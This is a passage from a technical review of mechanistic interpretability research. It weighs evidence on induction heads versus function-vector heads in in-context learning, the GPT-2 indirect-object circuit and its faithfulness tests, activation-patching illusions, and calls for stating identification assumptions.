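The second step needs a record that another head has already written, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do both steps. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

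Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour when the model reads a random sequence of tokens twice. On the second reading, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). They use random tokens so that the model can't rely on phrases memorised in training.

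The usual indicator, the prefix-matching score, covers only the first of these conditions. If the random sequence has $N$ tokens and $a_{i,j}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, one can write the score that *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}.$$

Position $N+t$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $t$ in the first, so an induction head should attend from $N+t$ to $t+1$. A score near 1 means the head puts almost all its attention there. A high score doesn't guarantee copying, however. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that scored well on prefix matching but lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

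Their target was the drop in loss between an early and a late token,

$$\Delta L = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token of a text. (They subtracted in the opposite order, but later papers mostly use this one, so that higher is better.) They called it the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed it the token-loss difference, which is harder to misread. A difference of 0.4, measured in natural logarithms, means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

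### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already found induction heads in tiny models without MLPs and determined from the weights how the heads worked. They then studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to find out whether these heads were responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size.

The first evidence came from training histories. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

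Changes in the models' predictions of individual words also fitted the account. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better during this window at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in text prediction would not have made them worse at this word.

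Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that timing can mislead. A model might first learn to combine heads across layers during this window, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. They also had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so a coincidence in timing was less surprising.

They next altered the architecture. When a head decides where to attend, it compares the current token with a "key" vector at each earlier position. In the altered models, each head could learn to blend a token's key with the previous token's:

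$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This makes the helper head in the earlier layer unnecessary, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. On Saphra's grid, this is causal evidence from training. It is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, although blended keys would help any other mechanism that depends on the previous token.

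The strongest evidence came from removing heads from small models. In models without MLPs, almost all the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because a head and an MLP may produce an effect together. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models.

For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a high prefix-matching score also attended to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. Another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task, where a month and a fruit ("June grape") are labelled 1 and a colour and an animal ("purple frog") are labelled 2.

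They also argued that the mechanism they had worked out in small models could extend naturally from matching identical tokens to matching similar meanings, and that their measurements looked similar in small and large models. The table gives their ratings of the evidence that induction heads do *most* in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
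|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Altered architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | – |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | – | – | Plausibility only |
| Mechanism decoded from weights | Weak | – | – |
| Similarity across sizes | – | – | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* rates the overall case for the more modest claim, that induction heads do *some* in-context learning, as strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones. These ratings seem fair for in-context learning as the paper measured it.

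### Two targets with one name

The other meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning. The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" contains two worked examples and a question, and a model that has picked up the task answers "Cairo". This ability made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, famous.

Olsson and colleagues described both meanings and chose the loss measure because it didn't depend on which tasks they picked. They accepted that it couldn't isolate particular behaviours, but said that it correlates with few-shot tasks on average. In their classification example, the labels already appear in the prompt, so a head can find a similar line and copy its label. Copying can't complete the capitals prompt, where "Cairo" never appears, so the classification example doesn't connect the two meanings. The translation head comes closer to what few-shot learning needs, though they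 suspected that later layers had to process its output.

Olsson and colleagues found that, after the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. This makes it unlikely to be a good measure of learning from examples, because GPT-3 attracted attention largely for being so much better at this than smaller models. They listed the constancy among their unexplained curiosities. They also found that large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which a comparison starting at token 50 leaves out.

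Later papers did not always distinguish the two meanings of in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) credits the GPT-3 paper, which was about few-shot learning, with first observing in-context learning in large language models, then says that Olsson and colleagues "attributed this ability" to induction heads.

Some direct evidence also supported the few-shot claim. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the small fraction of heads with the highest induction scores. This reduced the benefit of examples on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, according to the summary in Sabry and Belz (2025), *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, though, the ablation also removed some heads of another kind.

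### Function-vector heads

Eric Todd's group and Roee Hendel's group had independently found a rival mechanism. For the capitals task, one can average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that pair countries with their capitals, then add these averages together to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model name capitals. The heads used to build this vector are called function-vector (FV) heads.

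To find them, Yin and Steinhardt took a few-shot prompt and shuffled the answers among the examples, which makes the task hard to infer. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. The head's FV score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average.

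They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and FV scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, with a typical FV head ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing more and more of the top induction heads will soon remove FV heads as well.

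Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations in two ways. First, they removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, in order of score, by replacing each head's output with its average. Then they repeated this but kept the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing FV heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten examples before the question.

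Without this precaution, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier work had found, but removing FV heads hurt it even more. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing FV heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

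Unlike few-shot accuracy, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The few-shot results are therefore compatible with those of Olsson and colleagues, who had good evidence about the token-loss difference, which few-shot accuracy does not follow closely.

In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads, even though Olsson's ablations were strongest in small models. The rule about sparing heads may explain this, since 2% of the heads in the smallest Pythia model is a single head, and sparing the wrong one could hide the effect.

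The comparison also favours FV heads because of how researchers identify them. They identify induction heads by an attention pattern on random tokens, but FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers, so it isn't very surprising that FV heads matter for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which guards against heads that help only on the tasks used to choose them, but the FV score is still much closer to what the test measures. The evidence against the induction account still stands, because the finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones doesn't depend on how researchers chose the FV heads to remove. But that finding covers only induction heads outside the top 2% of FV heads. A head that does both jobs might still contribute something through induction.

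### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many strong FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no heads changed from FV heads to induction heads.

They conjecture that learning the simple induction mechanism helps a model to learn the better FV mechanism. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before FV heads did. But some FV heads never had high induction scores.

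Alternatively, FV heads might combine induction with something else, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But the boundary between the mechanisms may not be sharp. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. It found heads that are arranged much like an induction circuit but pass on the operation "+1" instead of a token. If such heads count as induction heads, the 2022 hypothesis looks more plausible, since it allowed for heads that match and copy abstract things.

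Testing whether induction is a necessary stepping stone requires intervening on training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two billion-parameter models, one normally and one with less training signal for copying. When a pair of tokens recurred in a text, the second model got no training signal for predicting the pair's second token. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, and the model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences ended 66% below the ordinary model's. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect when the researchers checked at step 5,000, so the damage to copying came from which tokens they ignored.

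The model with less copying could still do few-shot learning. It averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks whose answers can't simply be extracted from the question, against 20.6% for the ordinary model, and it still developed FV heads. Few-shot learning also appeared at a similar point in training in both models, although it should have appeared later in the altered model if it depended on induction heads forming first. The main comparison used one training run per condition, and the altered model could still copy to some extent, so a little induction might be enough for FV heads to develop. The result counts against the idea that few-shot learning requires many strong induction heads to form suddenly.

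Sabry and Belz instead tried to increase induction-head activity by mixing sequences of 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 tokens, into the training data. The activity rose, but as with BERT's grammar heads, the ability it was supposed to indicate did not improve. Scores on standard few-shot tests hardly changed (24.3 against 24.2 at best for the billion-parameter models), and on simpler tasks the billion-parameter model trained without the repeated sequences did best.

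Yet removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and hurt it most in the ordinary models. Sabry and Belz conclude that the extra activity was largely redundant. They compared induction heads only with random heads, so some of the harm might again come from induction heads that also have high FV scores.

The relative importance of the two kinds of head also depends on how a model acquires its layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants. One variant grew during training by duplicating some of its layers, and the other ran a block of layers twice on each input. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on FV heads and the token-loss difference more on induction heads, as Yin and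 Steinhardt had found. But removing a larger share of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the variants than in the ordinary model. Duplication may be part of the reason in the grown model, where ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early ones. The claim that induction heads barely matter for few-shot learning therefore applies to particular models, as well as to a particular measure of in-context learning.

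### Choosing the target

Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone proposing a theory must choose which phenomenon it explains, and that AI researchers often make this choice without stating it. In research on induction heads, the choice can reverse the conclusion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their in-context learning to chance. The task was to predict artificial token sequences from the patterns in them, for which induction is well suited, so the result does not refute Yin and Steinhardt.

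Another weakness of the token-loss difference is that a model can improve it by getting worse at early tokens. The looped model in Kapl's experiment gained more from context than the ordinary one, but its loss was higher even at the end of the text. Anyone who uses the difference should also report the two losses it compares.

The token-loss difference also depends heavily on repetition. In the model that Şahin and colleagues had discouraged from copying, it got worse over training even as few-shot learning emerged. When they recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues had tied to induction heads was probably mostly the result of models learning to copy.

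Few-shot accuracy can also mix abilities, because a model can score points by repeating labels it has seen. Many tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues reran their tests with examples whose answers always differed from the correct one. On three tasks involving whole sentences, the ordinary model's average accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Across all 34 tasks, it fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, while the accuracy of the model with less copying rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. Even when an experiment measures few-shot accuracy directly, researchers can therefore credit induction heads, or any other component, with learning a task when the model has only repeated a label.

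## The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects

Induction heads also appear in the best-known claim about a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chooses between two names at the end of a sentence, which is a more precise target than "in-context learning". Their evidence came from the trained model, mostly from interventions on it. Other researchers have since examined those interventions closely, so this is a good case for asking what such experiments can establish.

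### Choosing between two names

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (the person who receives something) and John is the subject. A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

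The target metric was the logit difference between the indirect object and the other name in the sentence. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. GPT-2 small's average difference in favour of the indirect object was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. It gave the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

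Completing the sentence correctly is harder than giving the right name a higher probability than the other name. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is more probable than every other token. The circuit is an account of why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John", and doesn't cover why it predicts a name at all.

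### Working back from the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that fed into those heads, and so on. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component that receives it. They developed a narrower version, path patching, which replaces the output only along chosen connections. They took the replacement output from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and neither earlier name was the right answer.

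In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are these.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route. With the help of previous-token heads, they attend to the word just after the first "John".
2. At the last word of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up this record and pass it on. It steers later heads away from "John".
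3. Three name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Separate evidence supports each step. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the connections from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John".

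"Interpretability in the Wild" also separated the effects of two signals the S-inhibition heads might pass on, the name to avoid and its position, by using inputs in which one of them was wrong. Both signals had an effect, but position had the larger one. So GPT-2 seems to rely more on something like "ignore the second name" than on "ignore John".

The induction heads in this circuit mark where a name occurred before, rather than continuing a pattern as they did in the previous section. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this. Someone who had identified these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens would not have guessed this function.

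Two other classes of attention head complicate this account. Negative name movers attend to the same names as the name movers but lower those names' logits, which may protect the model from confident mistakes. The researchers discovered backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit.

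This is a serious problem for ablation as evidence, because removing a component that the intact network relies on may have little effect if other components take over its role. Someone who had only removed the name movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Path patching detected their contribution because it held the other heads' direct contributions fixed.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The researchers never replaced any MLPs when testing it, so "the circuit alone" means the 26 heads plus all of GPT-2's MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first left performance good, but removing all of these together destroyed it. The MLPs therefore do something the task needs that the explanation does not cover.

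### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over sentences with three different names. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit. Faithfulness requires the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56. This is a difference between two averages, so errors can cancel. A circuit that overshot on half the sentences and undershot equally on the other half would get a perfect score.

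A simpler circuit had a gap of only 0.1. It would be preferable if faithfulness were the only criterion, even though it omits the backup and negative heads, which demonstrably affect the output.

Completeness is supposed to catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing one of them would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the explanation. The test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and see whether the two still match. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

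$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, removing the mechanism that the circuit contains would disable the circuit but leave the model working.

There are too many sets to check them all. When the researchers chose sets at random, or removed one class of heads at a time, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the simpler circuit did not. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference, and the simpler circuit's gaps were about as large. Any approximate account has a worst case, and these sets mixed heads from different classes for no obvious reason. Still, a gap this large means that GPT-2 has ways of doing the task, or failing at it, that the circuit does not capture.

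Minimality rules out passengers. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, especially since the researchers could choose the $K$ that made each head's effect largest.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction on the intact model. If GPT-2 relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is some of the cleanest evidence in the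 paper because it involved no ablation. But it is stronger evidence that GPT-2 discards repeated names than that these 26 heads are responsible, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### What replaces a removed head

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make.

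| Choice | In the 87% test | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads | Single neurons, or whole layers |
| What to replace | A head's whole output | Its output as read by one later component |
| Replacement value | Average over three-name sentences | Zero, or the value from one other sentence |
| Token positions | Specific positions | All positions |
| Direction | Start from a normal run and remove information | Start from a corrupted run and restore information |
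| Which parts to change | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit itself |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same six choices. They then varied the choices on three published circuits, including this one, and concluded that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes.

If Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over ordinary test sentences, the circuit could have scored well without detecting repeated names. One name occurs twice in every such sentence, so the averages would still contain the information that a name had been repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes this information but keeps what those sentences share with the originals, such as their grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally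 that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

Wang and colleagues also made a more detailed claim than their test of the whole circuit could check. They described which heads feed which, but the test kept or replaced entire heads, so a head inside the circuit kept all its connections, including ones they didn't describe. They tested particular connections one step at a time with path patching, but we can't conclude from the 87% that those connections are enough by themselves.

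A score that varies with the ablation method can still be informative. Different ablations test different things, so we should expect their scores to differ. But it is misleading to quote the 87% as a property of the circuit alone, or to compare it with the score of another circuit measured with a different ablation method.

### Stricter tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar requirements into statistical tests and applied three demanding tests to six published circuits.

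- **Equivalence:** on a random sentence, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, $P(\Delta > 0)$ should be close to ½.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed connections from those.

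Programmers had written two of the circuits into a model by hand. These two served as a check on the tests, since a good test should pass them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing descriptions of code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
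| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The most studied circuit in the field therefore failed all three tests, but the failures are less serious than they sound. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would fail as completely as one that couldn't do the task. Since the indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference on average, it was likely to fail. The independence test is also strict. If some names are easier for GPT-2 than others, the remainder's scores might rise and fall with the full model's even if the remainder could no longer choose the right name.

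The circuit's failure on the minimality test is more informative. It means at least one connection in the circuit made no more difference than connections added at random, even though every head had passed Wang's version of the test. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues tested connections instead of heads and, unlike Wang, did not look for conditions that would make each one seem important.

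They also compared the circuits with random circuits, a much easier standard, and found the published circuits were far from random subsets of the model. Removing a fifth of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well they approximated the model. Together with Wang's results, this suggests that the indirect-object circuit contains heads that matter, but its boundaries are partly arbitrary.

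### Other sizes and checkpoints

All of these tests used one set of weights. *Interpretability in the Wild* includes a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. Only a small number of heads directly affected the logit difference in that model too, but some of them did not attend to the two names, so the larger model may do something more complicated.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is more optimistic, as its title indicates. But consistency across training could mean that the same heads keep the same functions, or that the functions persist while different heads take them over. Models of different sizes have no heads in common, so only the functions and the overall procedure can carry over between them. That would be enough for someone who wants to know how language models tend to handle two names, but not for someone who plans to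 monitor or edit a particular head.

Finding similar circuits in many models is also weaker evidence than it looks if researchers use the same ablation each time, because any distortion the ablation introduces would recur in each model.

### The right answer by an unused route

The experiments so far replaced the outputs of whole components. Since features are directions, researchers also patch single directions within a component, and this can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its input is a number $x$, its hidden layer holds three activations, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

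$$\mathbf{h} = (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = h_3 + 2h_2.$$

The network copies $x$ to the output through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. A nonzero $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero in every ordinary run, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Take a run with $x = 3$, where the hidden layer is $(3, 0, 3)$, and patch from it into a run with $x = 1$, where the hidden layer is $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 3)$ and an output of 3, as one would expect. Now patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ instead, which does not involve $h_3$. With $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, so that the direction has length one,

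$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + \big[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})\big]\,\mathbf{v} = (1,0,1) + (1,1,0) = (2,1,1),$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the hidden layer of the first run. The output is $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$.

By the usual standard this is a perfect result, because the output is exactly what the other run would have produced. But the network never used this route itself. The patch took the difference between the two runs in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and added part of it to $h_2$, which does affect the output.

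Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position signal, which steers the name movers away from the wrong name, in an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the model's answers. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name.

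For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name, and a larger fall means that it prefers the wrong one.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
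| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "disconnected part" plays the role of $h_1$. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so in at least 2,304 dimensions a change to the hidden activations makes no difference to anything later. Removing that part of the MLP direction should have been harmless, but it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP, which ought to carry over anything the MLP knows about the names' positions, slightly strengthened the right answer. (In the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the name movers ignore when deciding where to attend.)

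The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in places that the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and looking for evidence besides the effect on the answer.

This warning applies most strongly to directions trained to change the answer. It applies less to the Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the transcoder learned them without reference to the answer "Sacramento".

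### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the MLP result as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations, which vary in directions that later components ignore because nothing prevents such variation.

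They mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, Makelov and colleagues consider the $h_3$ direction genuine. The part of it that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output in the example would be 1.4 instead of 3.

This calculation uses the vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction with a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives 3 and $h_3$ passes, but so does the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the illusion larger, but the calculation shows the opposite.) Both pass because the network has a single output, so the relevant part of any direction lies along $(0, 2, 1)$, and patching along that always works. Without rescaling, the illusory direction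 keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than $h_3$. The test therefore can't correctly distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling. It has more information to use in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

The example has a deeper difficulty, which both sides recognise. One can describe the hidden layer using the directions $(1,1,0)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $h_3$, and the output is then

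$$y = x - x + x.$$

In this description, $(1,1,0)$ carries a copy of the input and $(1,-1,0)$ always cancels it. The patch changes the first term but not the second, which gives $3 - 1 + 1 = 3$. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour equally well. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial here, and base their argument on real models, where attention heads and MLPs provide natural boundaries.

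They give two reasons for doubting that the MLP in GPT-2 contains meaningful signals that happen to cancel. First, near-perfect cancellation between strong signals seems unlikely to be common. Second, they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what this MLP learned.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by about 50% with very little change in the model's output. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference.

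That is true of a model that gives the two names nearly equal odds, but GPT-2 strongly favoured the right one. On a sentence with the average logit difference, the patch would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Their results also show that a component can matter even if patching it rarely flips the answer. When they looked for the position signal in single heads of the same layer, every head scored 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads. Yet when they patched the layer's heads together, leaving out either of those two reduced the effect most, and they agree with Wang and colleagues that these heads carry the signal. When several heads contribute to the same behaviour, changing one of them may never be enough to flip the answer.

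The GPT-2 example is less dramatic than the one from the tiny network, because the patch along the unused route rarely produced the other answer. But it still justifies the warning, because it shows that a fitted direction can have a sizeable effect in a component that contributes almost nothing.

The disagreement about the word "illusion" matters little for explanation. Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows how GPT-2 would respond to activations of that kind. But whether the MLP contains no position signal or two that cancel, it makes almost no net contribution to the choice between the names on ordinary sentences. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude from the patch that the direction explains why GPT-2 predicts "Mary".

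### Validation and identification

The two circuits that Wang and colleagues compared contained different heads, but both were close to the full model in faithfulness, so faithfulness could not determine which was right. In causal inference, evidence identifies an answer if, together with stated assumptions, it rules out the alternatives. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification", and that interpretability researchers often report a validation score where they need an identification argument.

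They list three assumptions behind the use of activation patching to support a circuit.

- The circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate routes that are normally dormant.
- The metric measures the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

Economists routinely state such assumptions when they claim that a policy had an effect, so readers can argue about whether the assumptions hold. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

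Their evidence that this is not yet normal practice comes from two audits. In the first, one person coded ten papers, and none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions partially and four did not state them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two issues, and another three did so with caveats. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. Nineteen of the 30 substituted validation for identification under a strict rule for resolving the coders' disagreements, and 26 did under a lenient one.

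These numbers are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the sample cannot show how common the problem is. For the 30, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. A section on assumptions would be in the body of a paper, so failing to find one in 30 abstracts shows very little. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A later recoding agreed even less with the settled answers on this question (0.08). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect.

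The indirect-object paper is also a poor example of the fault, because it did consider parallel routes. Its completeness test exists to detect them, and the backup name movers are a dormant route that ablation activates. Wang and colleagues reported both the backups and the circuit's failure on the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu nevertheless say that Wang and colleagues never stated that their circuit covers every route and did not engage with the possibility of parallel ones. Lin and Liu also give the circuit 10 heads instead of 26. Wang and colleagues did leave largely implicit how much their scores depended on the choice of ablation.

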